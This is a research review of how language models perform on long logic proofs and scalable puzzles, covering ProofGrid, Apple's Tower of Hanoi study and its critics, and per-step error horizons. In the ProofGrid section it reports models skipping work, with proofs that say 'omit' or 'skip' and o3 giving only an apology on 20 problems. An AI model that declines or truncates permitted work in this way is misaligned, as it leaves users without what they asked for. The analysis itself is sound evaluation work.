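The harder task, PL2-PW, has 200 problems about electronic circuits with a fault somewhere. The generator takes a formula and treats each connective in it as a gate, a small component that computes "not", "and", "or" and so on. For each gate it adds one atom for the gate's output and one for the statement that the gate works normally. The formula ¬A ∧ B, for example, gives a circuit with two gates:

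```
N1 ==> (G1 <==> ~A)          if gate 1 works, its output is "not A"
N2 ==> (G2 <==> (G1 & B))    if gate 2 works, its output is "G1 and B"
~A & B                       the inputs should make the final output true
~G2                          but the final output is false

Goal:  ~N1 | ~N2             at least one gate is faulty
```

To prove the goal, suppose both gates work. A is false, so G1 is true. B is true as well, so G2 is true, which contradicts the fourth premise.

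The real problems are much bigger, with a median of ten premises and 18 atoms, which allow 262,144 truth assignments. The generator also rewrites every gate description in one of two equivalent forms, chosen at random, to disguise it. The models' proofs were about ten times as long as their proofs on PL1-PW.

| Model | PL1-PW lenient | PL1-PW strict | PL2-PW lenient | PL2-PW strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
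| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 92% | 94% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 84% | 87% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 78% | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 92% | 67% | 62% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 62% | 41% | 3% |
| o3 | 80% | 53% | 39% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 60% | 36% | 3% |
| Grok-4 | 85% | 59% | 26% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 93% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 found an essentially valid argument for 82% of the problems under lenient grading, but only 3% of its proofs were free of errors under strict grading. Nearly every model's strict score is very low, which hides differences between the models, but the lenient scores greatly overstate how many of the proofs are usable as written.

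Claude Opus 4.5 tied for first place on PL1-PW but scored 14% on PL2-PW. Different token limits may explain part of the drop. Arkoudas and Batzoglou gave it 12,000 to 32,000 tokens for reasoning, while GPT-5.2 could produce up to 112,000 tokens in total.

In many of their failures, the weaker models did not really attempt a proof. Half of DeepSeek-V3's 200 proofs contained words such as "omit" or "skip" in place of the argument. o3 returned only an apology for 20 problems. In one apology, it wrote that a full solution would take several hundred lines, but Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same problem in 74 lines.

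### Accuracy against problem size

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also sorted the PL2-PW problems by size, meaning the total number of symbols in the premises and the goal, and plotted lenient accuracy for the 12 best models. All the problems follow one template, so the same method works for small and large ones. A model that solves the small problems has presumably found the method, so if it fails on the large ones, that is probably because it can't carry the method through.

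The 12 models fall into three groups:

| Models | On the smallest problems | As size grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 | High accuracy | Gentle decline; Gemini 3.1 Pro stays nearly perfect |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Somewhat lower | Steep fall, to under 40% on the largest for all but Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| The rest, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 | Mostly poor | Little left to lose |

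These curves make it unlikely that all language models share a single complexity ceiling. Only the middle group shows the sudden drop that people usually call an accuracy collapse. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have a ceiling, but if so, it lies beyond the largest problems in this test. GPT-5.1 scored twice as high as GPT-5, which came out about three months earlier.

The ranking of models also changes with the task. In another part of ProofGrid, models fill in missing pieces of proofs with a median length of 399 lines. GPT-5.4 completed 51% of these proofs, GPT-5.2 35%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 25% and Claude Opus 4.5 none. For the first three models, success was almost unrelated to proof length. Most gaps needed only a line or two, and the rest of the proof made it fairly clear what belonged there. A long proof is evidently not a problem in itself when a model has to write only small parts of it.

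### Errors per line

The rate of small slips is the number of repairs divided by the number of lines. On PL2-PW, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, with 3.9 slips per 100 lines, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 5.7 and GPT-5.2 with 7.6. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 52. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 14% of the problems, so writing lines with few slips is a different skill from finding a valid argument.

The average rate of slips is also a poor guide to how often a whole proof will be free of them. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's slips were scattered at random, only about 5% of 50-line proofs would have none, and proofs in this task are typically longer than that. Yet 44% of its proofs passed the strict checker, so the slips must be concentrated in some of the proofs. That would happen if, for example, the model misread a rule and repeated the mistake throughout a proof.

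Real logical errors also cluster in a minority of proofs. On the next task, PL3-PW, Gemini 3.1 Pro made roughly 1,046 of them, all in 61 of the 300 proofs. GPT-5.2 made about 138, spread over 58 proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate per line was nearly three times as high (2.5% against 0.9%), although the two models made logical errors in almost the same number of proofs. Many of the errors were elementary. GPT-5.2 once derived A15 from "A16 or A15", a step it reliably rejects when asked about it separately.

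### Pigeons, colours and parity

PL3-PW uses the simpler proof language, in which the word "from" replaces all the named rules. Its 300 problems come from eight families, several of which logicians use to test automatic theorem provers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou kept the problems fairly small. For each one, at least one automatic prover found a proof of fewer than 300 steps.

Under lenient checking, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72%, GPT-5.2 53%, Grok-4 48%, Claude Opus 4.5 44% and GPT-4o 1%. Strict scores were only three to five points lower for most of the leading models. Because "from" leaves no rules to misapply, this small difference supports the view that the much larger gaps between strict and lenient scores on PL2-PW were mainly due to NDL's notation.

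The averages hide large differences between families:

| Family | What the model has to prove | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | The last statement in a series of implications | Nearly all solved by most of the best models; o3 68% |
| Pyramids | The top task can be done | Nearly all solved by most of the best models; Grok-4 60% |
| Graph colouring | Three colours are not enough for a given network | Eight models at or above about half |
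| De Bruijn | All statements in a ring are true, if any two neighbours that agree make them all true | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 100%; Gemini 3.0 Pro 20% |
| Pigeonhole | Pigeons that stop at resting places on the way can't each have a hole | Among the four hardest |
| Counting | A set can't be split into equal groups of a given size | Among the four hardest |
| Tseitin | The parity of a network does not add up | Among the four hardest |
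| Subset cardinality | "At least half" on one side of a network conflicts with "at most half" on the other | No model reached 40% |

Tseitin problems are easiest to explain with a triangle. Each of its three links, x, y and z, is either on or off:

```
          A
       x / \ y
        /   \
       B-----C
          z
```

A corner is odd if an odd number of its links are on. The atom A means that the top corner is odd, and B and C mean the same for the other two corners. The goal is to prove that the top corner can't be the only odd one. If B is false, x and z are both on or both off. If C is false, the same holds for y and z. So x and y match as well, and A is also false.

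For a larger network, a person would count the links that are on at each corner and add up the counts. The total must be even, because each link is counted at both ends. If exactly one corner had an odd count, the total would be odd, so that is impossible. The model, however, is given only a list of formulas, with no network or numbers, and the formulas contradict each other only when all of them are combined.

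Arkoudas and Batzoglou think the hardest families are hard because language models are good at detecting conflicts among a few formulas but poor at recovering a total or parity that depends on all of them. They did not test this explanation directly, but problem size doesn't account for the results, since some easier families have larger problems than the hard ones.

In more than a dozen of the 70 colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the bare formulas as a description of a network. For one of them, it found four points that were all linked to each other and built its proof around the fact that three colours aren't enough for four such points.

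On other problems, models wrongly answered that the conclusion was unprovable. GPT-5.2 left one proof empty and gave a truth assignment that supposedly made the premises true and the conclusion false. No such assignment exists, because every PL3-PW problem is provable. This resembles the drift towards "unprovable" in ProLong, but here that answer can't earn any marks.

### The same logic in a harder system

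The problems in PL4-PW require proofs in a Hilbert system with three axiom patterns. Of the 200 problems, 180 come from the same source as the PL1-PW problems, and they are shorter on average. Most have premises, which makes them easier than problems that must be proved from the axioms alone.

Claude Opus 4.5, which had solved 99% of PL1-PW, solved 14% of these problems under lenient checking. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 71% (55% under strict checking), followed by GPT-5.2 with 39% (26% strict). On 50 harder problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved six, GPT-5.2 three and Gemini 3.0 Pro one. The other five models Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested on these harder problems solved none.

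Models fail to prove some statements that look trivial. Of ten leading models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 could prove A ⇒ ¬¬A, in 9 and 25 steps respectively. Most of the solved problems had a proof of fewer than 30 lines, which is not long by ProofGrid's standards. The proofs are difficult because the model has to choose which formulas to put into the axiom patterns, as in the third line of the Hilbert proof of P ⇒ P. When the strongest models misused modus ponens, they usually applied an "if" statement to a formula that didn't match its left-hand side.

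### One line of argument or several

Some kinds of step are also harder than others in ordinary reasoning. In *Linear Reasoning vs. Proof by Cases*, Ji, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared 511 problems solvable by a single line of argument with 511 that need proof by cases. The problems are in plain English, and the model has to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown.

One of the case problems concerns Billy, a student who majors in either maths or physics. The premises are that nobody tall majors in physics, that everyone who isn't tall studies quantum computing, and that maths majors don't study it. The model has to judge whether Billy either majors in physics or studies quantum computing, but not both. If he majors in maths, he doesn't study quantum computing, so he must be tall, and he neither majors in physics nor studies quantum computing. If he majors in physics, he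 isn't tall, so he also studies quantum computing. The conclusion is false in both cases, but a model has to work through both to determine that.

| Model, without worked examples in the prompt | Single line | By cases | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 51% | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 47% | 34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 64% | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 70% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
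| o4-mini | 91% | 80% | 11 |

All six models did worse on the case problems. Replacing the nouns with meaningless strings of letters left the gaps roughly the same, so familiarity with the subject matter doesn't explain them. Proof length may explain part of the gaps, because a proof by cases needs a separate argument for each case and so tends to have more steps. The gap was smallest for o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025.

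These scores cover only answers. Ji and colleagues also had GPT-4o write proofs, and used GPT-4o to judge whether they followed the same reasoning as proofs by human experts. By that measure, 46% of its first attempts at the case problems succeeded, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 96% of the problems. Ji and colleagues also had people check the proofs, because they did not trust a model to mark a kind of proof that models often get wrong. ProofGrid avoids this problem by checking proofs with an ordinary program.

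## Ruling out a collapse caused by the test itself

A test can be unfair even if its checker is exact. If a problem has no solution, or if its answer is longer than the model is allowed to write, the model scores zero however well it reasons. A few such problems at the hard end of a test look exactly like a collapse in accuracy. The most widely discussed report of a collapse, from researchers at Apple, contained both kinds of problem, and readers can learn from the debate that followed what to check before believing such a result.

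### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, moving only forwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
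| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *n* blocks into a given order | Grows roughly in line with *n* |

A simulator replayed every answer, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The models included two matched pairs: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model gave 25 answers at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer.

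On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest.

Two further findings made the paper famous. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning traces got longer, but near the point of collapse they got shorter, even though most of the token limit was still unused. The models also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping as they did without it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers. They published the paper in June 2025 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

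Within days, Opus and Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiments. "C. Opus" was Anthropic's model Claude Opus. In a revised version, Lawsen removed the model's name, because the preprint server does not accept an AI system as an author, and softened a central claim to say only that the Tower of Hanoi tests "risk" exceeding the output limits. Lawsen later called the comment a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, but by then many people had taken it seriously. Some of its objections are still correct, so each needs to be judged separately.

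### Room to write the answer

Moving ten disks means moving the top nine to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target, then the nine on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. Ten disks take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves.

The models had to write each move in a form such as [1, 0, 2], meaning "disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". If each move takes about ten tokens, the full lists of moves have the following lengths.

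| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Full lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 206 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

On this estimate, no model could have solved 13 disks, so the objection holds for the largest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the concern and dropped all results above 12 disks. Even 12 disks may have been too many, because the prompt asked for a complete list of moves for every solution the model explored in its trace and another in the answer, and two lists of that length do not fit in the model's output.

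The models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks, however, where there was plenty of room. Opus and Lawsen reached a different conclusion because they assumed that a model must write out the whole sequence again at every move, so that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves:

tokens ≈ 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)²

Apple's prompt did not ask for that. The formula also gives about 325,000 tokens for eight disks, five times the limit, yet R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. The formula puts the largest solvable puzzle at six disks. Opus and Lawsen made an arithmetic error when they reported that the limit would stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 at seven or eight disks, and that error produced the apparent match with the observed collapse.

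The position of the first mistake is better evidence. In the ten-disk puzzle, the first illegal move typically came about 100 moves into a solution of 1,023, and in the eight-disk puzzle about 40 to 50 moves into a solution of 255. A model that runs out of space or deliberately stops early leaves a list that is correct up to that point. Opus and Lawsen quote one model that stopped early with the remark that "the pattern continues". Neither running out of space nor stopping early explains an illegal move near the start.

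Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random token choices caused the collapse. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and one unlucky choice can spoil a long list. When the researchers made R1 always choose the most likely token, it failed slightly earlier, solving no eight-disk puzzles.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the output limit more directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. This supports Apple's result, but the change also altered the task, because a model that starts in the middle has to work out from the position of the disks which part of the plan comes next.

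In a second version, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns and began to struggle at four disks, a 15-move puzzle. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. If Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had run only this version, they would have reported a far lower limit for the same model.

A simpler check is to see why each answer ended. Services that run commercial models label each answer to show whether the model finished or hit the limit. Rameshkumar and colleagues inspected this label for every answer in their DeepRD tests, partly in response to Lawsen's comment. The reasoning models R1 and o3-mini rarely hit the limit, and their answers tended to get shorter as the lookahead grew. The ordinary models V3 and GPT-4o did hit it, at both small and large lookaheads. The limit therefore can't explain the collapse of the two reasoning models, but it may explain part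 of the gap between them and the ordinary ones.

### Puzzles with no solution

In Apple's River Crossing puzzle, the boat held two people for up to three pairs and three people for anything larger. Whether a solution exists depends on both numbers:

| Boat holds | Solvable for |
|---|---|
| 2 people | up to 3 pairs |
| 3 people | up to 5 pairs |
| 4 or more people | any number of pairs |

All of Apple's puzzles with six or more pairs were therefore impossible, so every model was bound to score zero on them. This objection is correct. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from the revised paper, though they said in their reply only that the puzzle's "dynamics" change from six pairs onwards, where the boat needs to hold four.

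They also argue that the error does not affect their conclusion, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, and the first mistake came at about the fourth. The reply is fair for those models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried it, so not all reasoning models of the time failed this early.

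Other puzzles can also be impossible to solve. With two jugs that hold 4 and 6 litres, for example, it is impossible to measure exactly 5 litres, because every reachable amount is even. A test generator that picks its numbers at random will sometimes produce such a problem. Running a conventional solver on every problem catches these cases.

### Long solutions to easy problems

Shojaee and colleagues measured complexity by the number of moves in the shortest solution. Opus and Lawsen objected that this mixes up the work of finding a solution with the work of writing it down. The Tower of Hanoi needs very many moves, but a simple rule determines each one. The solver moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction round the pegs, and on the turns in between makes the only legal move that leaves that disk in place. River Crossing has no comparable rule for the smaller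 boats, so the solver has to search.

Apple's own results support the objection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few large River Crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web. They say they use the number of moves to track a model within one puzzle, not to compare puzzles. A later paper, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), treats solution length as only one of three properties that determine how well a model can learn a puzzle, along with the number of moves available and how local the effect of each move is.

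Even within one puzzle, solution length can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can be done in 197 crossings. It did worst on five pairs with a three-person boat, which takes only a fraction as many. The 100-pair puzzle is easy because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can repeat until everyone is across. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the safety rule is never broken. Five pairs is the most that a three-person boat can get across, and very few sequences of crossings work for them.

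Apple's River Crossing curve has the same weakness. The boat's capacity rises from two to three when the number of pairs rises from three to four, so the two points come from different puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi curve has no such change, and the objection about solution length does not invalidate it.

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. They reported very high accuracy with answers of under 5,000 tokens, but said they had run too few trials for a firm result. Even a firm result would show only that the models know the method, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model can reproduce the program from memory. Apple tested whether a model can carry out the method for hundreds of moves without a mistake, and a model that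 knows the method can still fail to do that.

The experiment in which Apple supplied the algorithm bears on this difference. Critics pointed out that the models already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so being given it would hardly help. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the same thing happened in Checker Jumping, where the method is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping is a blind search that tries every possible move from every position and backs up when stuck. Following it by hand is hardly easier than solving the puzzle unaided, so the second experiment adds little evidence. The Tower of Hanoi result still shows a failure of execution, because the supplied steps there lead straight to the answer.

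There is a separate dispute over whether a model should have to do this by hand. Lawrence Chan criticised the paper's broad conclusions in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). In a passage that The Decoder quoted, Chan asked why one should judge a language model alone when products such as ChatGPT let it run code. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who sets an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Both positions make sense, but they concern different systems. A collapse without tools is evidence about the model alone and does not predict how it performs when it can write and run a program.

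### Long inputs

Problems that need more proof steps usually have longer prompts. A model that fails on them may have made a mistake in the reasoning, or it may have missed something in the long text.

DeepRD's plain chains distinguish between these two explanations. To solve one, a model only has to keep finding the link that starts where the last one ended. Accuracy fell on long chains when the links were in random order, but all the models were nearly perfect when Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the same links in the order of the path. Reordering the links doesn't change the length of the prompt or the correct answer, so neither an input limit nor an output limit can explain the difference.

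The models may be failing to search the text, which is a narrower explanation than Rameshkumar and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning ability limits them. When the links are in order, a model can almost copy the answer from the prompt, but when they are shuffled, it has to search the whole list at every step. R1's traces also suggest a search failure, since in 15 of 20 cases where R1 wrongly reported that there was no path, it had missed a link that was in the prompt.

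In ProLong, depth and length rise together. Al-Negheimish and colleagues first tried to separate their effects with a statistical analysis of the main results. Length seemed to explain almost everything, and depth had no significant effect. But depth and length were so closely correlated (0.97, where 1 is perfect) that the analysis could not reliably separate their effects.

They then ran a better experiment, asking several questions about the same program. In the earlier library example, "may Ana borrow the atlas?" has depth 4. Without changing the program, one can also ask whether the atlas is loanable to her (depth 3), whether she is a member (depth 2) or whether she is registered (depth 1). They wrote 50 programs with a maximum depth of 10 and a median length of 2,604 tokens. For each program they asked one provable and one unprovable question at every even depth, for a total of 600 problems.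 The table shows the average accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models.

| Depth | Main test: median tokens | Main test: accuracy | Same programs at every depth: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99% | 86% |
| 2 | 197 | 99% | 83% |
| 4 | 351 | 98% | 77% |
| 6 | 690 | 90% | 77% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 70% | 68% |

A question of depth 0 only asks whether a certain fact is in the list. The models almost always answered correctly when the program was short, but were wrong about one time in seven when it was 2,600 tokens long. Length alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and increasing depth at constant length lowered it by another 17. In the new statistical analysis, both effects were significant and of comparable size, which contradicts the first analysis. At depth 10, the programs in the two tests are about equally long and, as expected,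 the scores nearly agree.

The split is less exact than it looks for two reasons. Most of a long program is irrelevant to a shallow question, so long programs add distraction as well as length. The main test's averages also include the two Qwen3.5 models, which often ran out of tokens even at depth 10, so the output limit may explain part of the drop in accuracy as depth increases. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger limit might raise accuracy on deep problems.

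### Answers that the marking program can't read

A model can also lose marks for the format of its answer, as the gap between strict and lenient checking in ProofGrid showed. Shojaee and colleagues filtered out answers that did not follow the requested format, while Rameshkumar and colleagues used a small language model to extract the path from the tested model's answer. Rameshkumar and colleagues also left out the rare requests that the service refused for being too long.

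In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) counted such answers as failures. They gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's four puzzles, as well as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring and Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find truth values that make a formula true. Each kind had five or six levels of difficulty. A program checked every answer against explicit rules and marked it "pass", "fail" if it was readable but broke a rule, or "collapse" if it was unreadable or unfinished.

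The average pass rate fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. There were large differences behind the average:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level 4.
- In Boolean satisfiability, most models failed from level 3 onwards, but GPT-5 Pro solved everything up to level 6.
- In Rubik's Cube, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve level 6.
- In Sudoku, only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved even level 1, and no model solved anything harder.

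Utsho and colleagues see a shared pattern in which reasoning breaks down beyond a threshold. Their "fail" marks are good evidence of real errors, such as moving a disk that is not on top of its stack. The "collapse" marks are much harder to interpret because a model could get one by losing track of the problem, making a formatting mistake or running out of tokens. Utsho and colleagues deliberately did not raise the token limit at the harder levels. Nearly half of Kimi K2's results were collapses, while GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the time and had almost none. A low score for Kimi K2 may therefore have a different cause from a low score for a model that mostly broke the rules.

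They also define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls most steeply, but even a gently falling curve has a steepest point, so finding one doesn't show a sudden collapse. The Sudoku results show no threshold because most models failed level 1, which was meant as a simple check that they understood the task. The required answer was a single string of 81 characters, so the format may have caused some of these failures.

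A marking program can also err in the model's favour. In Checker Jumping, a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour. The checking procedure that Utsho and colleagues published tests only whether the space in between is occupied, so it would accept a jump over a piece of the same colour.

### A checklist for a reported collapse

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Token limit | The length of a full answer plus a reasoning trace, compared with the limit, and a count of the answers that the limit cut off |
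| Solvability | A solution from a conventional solver for every problem, above all for the largest |
| Input length | Scores at different depths for prompts of the same length, and with the premises both shuffled and in order |
| Guessing rate | The score that a model would get by guessing at random, or by always giving the same answer |
| Output format | The number of answers that the marking program could not read, and whether they count as errors |
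| Tools allowed | Whether the models could run code, and whether the conclusion is about the model alone or the model with its tools |

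## Turning an accuracy curve into a number of reliable steps

When a fall in accuracy passes all these checks, a reader still has to work out what it means for a proof of a particular length. The usual method is to assume that every step has the same risk of error, estimate that risk from the curve, and calculate how many steps the model can reliably complete.

### If every step carries the same risk

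Let *p* be the per-step accuracy, the chance that a model gets one inference step right. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting two right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting *N* right in a row is *p*ᴺ. The 50% horizon is the number of steps at which this chance falls to one half. Setting *p*ᴺ = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

*N* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

For a stricter standard, such as 80% or 99%, one puts 0.8 or 0.99 in place of 0.5.

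| Per-step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.863 | 4.7 steps | 1.5 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

A model that gets 99% of its steps right fails on half of 69-step proofs. If the whole proof must be right 99% of the time, that model is reliable for only one step.

When per-step accuracy *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Increasing *p* from 98% to 99% raises the horizon from 34 steps to 69. Increasing it from 99% to 99.5% adds half as many percentage points but doubles the horizon again, to 138.

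### Small gains per step, large gains in length

In a 2023 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that language models were bound to fail on long outputs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. When a model's score on short tasks rises from 99% to 99.9%, the length of task it can complete grows tenfold, even though progress seems to have stalled.

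One study tested models on a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists 100 common words, each with a number. The model then receives one word per turn and has to add its number to a running total. Without written reasoning, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, lost the correct total within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. This implies an average per-step accuracy of at most 95.5% (0.955^15 ≈ 0.5), well below its accuracy on the first word, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way.

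Reasoning models did far better. Sinha and colleagues gave them all the words at once and searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives for their results.

| Model | Longest list | Implied per-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
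| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled lists 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its per-step accuracy was less than 0.2 percentage points higher. A hundred one-step questions would probably not have revealed this difference. The lengths are approximate, because Sinha and colleagues ran only 20 to 50 trials for each of the most expensive models. They also apply only to looking up and adding numbers, so they are not evidence that GPT-5 can write a 2,176-step proof.

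### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted *p* to three kinds of task:

- **Grid:** rotate and shift the contents of a 3 × 3 grid.
- **Pointers:** keep track of seven variables while instructions move and change their values.
- **Alliances:** keep track of who is allied with whom among ten agents. Each step adds an alliance or a rivalry, and the model has to work out every relationship that follows from it.

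Each task came in ten lengths, from 5 to 50 steps, with 40 trials per model at each length. The five models were already old, and none was a specialised reasoning model. The table gives the fitted per-step accuracies.

| Model | Grid | Pointers | Alliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.684 |
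| GPT-4o mini | 0.688 | 0.634 | 0.5 or lower |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 | 0.767 | 0.5 or lower |

Claude's 50% horizon is therefore 53 steps on pointers, 9 on the grid and 4.7 on alliances. Every model failed most of the alliance problems even at five steps, the shortest length, with Claude solving 35%, Gemini 33% and Llama none. One reason may be that a step is much bigger in this task, since a single new alliance can change many of the 45 relationships among ten agents.

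These horizons are more trustworthy when the formula fits well, and the fit varies a great deal. The next table compares Claude's measured accuracy with the accuracy that its fitted *p* predicts.

| Steps | Pointers: predicted | Pointers: measured | Grid: predicted | Grid: measured | Alliances: predicted | Alliances: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 98% | 69% | 58% | 48% | 35% |
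| 10 | 88% | 90% | 48% | 25% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 77% | 68% | 23% | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| 30 | 68% | 58% | 11% | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 40 | 59% | 58% | 5% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| 50 | 52% | 55% | 3% | 10% | 0% | 5% |

The fit is good on pointers. On the other two tasks, accuracy falls faster than predicted at first and then levels off. Chapra and colleagues write that the alliance horizon of 4.7 steps matches the point where measured accuracy crosses 50%, but their shortest problems had five steps, and accuracy on those was already down to 35%. That score alone would give a horizon of 3.3 steps. The fitted value is higher because Claude got nine alliance problems right at 25 steps or more. Such successes are almost impossible if *p* is low, so they raise the estimate even if they were lucky guesses.

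Chapra and colleagues compared each model's written steps with the correct ones and found that 14.5% of all correct answers came after a mistake in the reasoning. For Claude, the share was 8% on pointers and 56% on alliances.

The fitted values also depend on the prompt. At 15 steps, Claude solved none of 20 alliance problems with the standard prompt, but 20% with a prompt that gave each agent a numbered slot. The paper's practical advice is also too generous. It warns against using a model with a *p* below 0.93 for more than about 20 steps, but by the formula, a model with a *p* of 0.93 fails three times out of four at that length.

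### When errors cluster

A strict checker rejects a proof at its first error, so *p* in the formula must be the accuracy of a step when all earlier steps were right. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an incorrect one. Errors therefore cluster, which makes flawless proofs more common than they would be if errors were independent and had the same average rate. For example, if 1% of all steps are wrong, 37% of 100-step proofs are flawless when errors are independent, compared with about 82% when errors come in runs of about five.

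A proof fails if it contains even one error, so further errors can't lower accuracy. Chapra and colleagues argue that real accuracy must fall faster than *p*ᴺ because one error makes later ones more likely, but that effect only adds errors to proofs that have already failed.

Sinha and colleagues found that when they planted wrong totals in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes on later turns, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger non-reasoning models also showed this effect, but the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not. Self-conditioning matters for long tasks that can tolerate some errors, but it cannot explain the first error in a proof because there are no earlier errors to cause it.

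A model may also notice a mistake in its reasoning trace and fix it before it answers. In that case, *p* is the chance that a step is right in the finished proof, and the formula still works as long as that chance stays the same.

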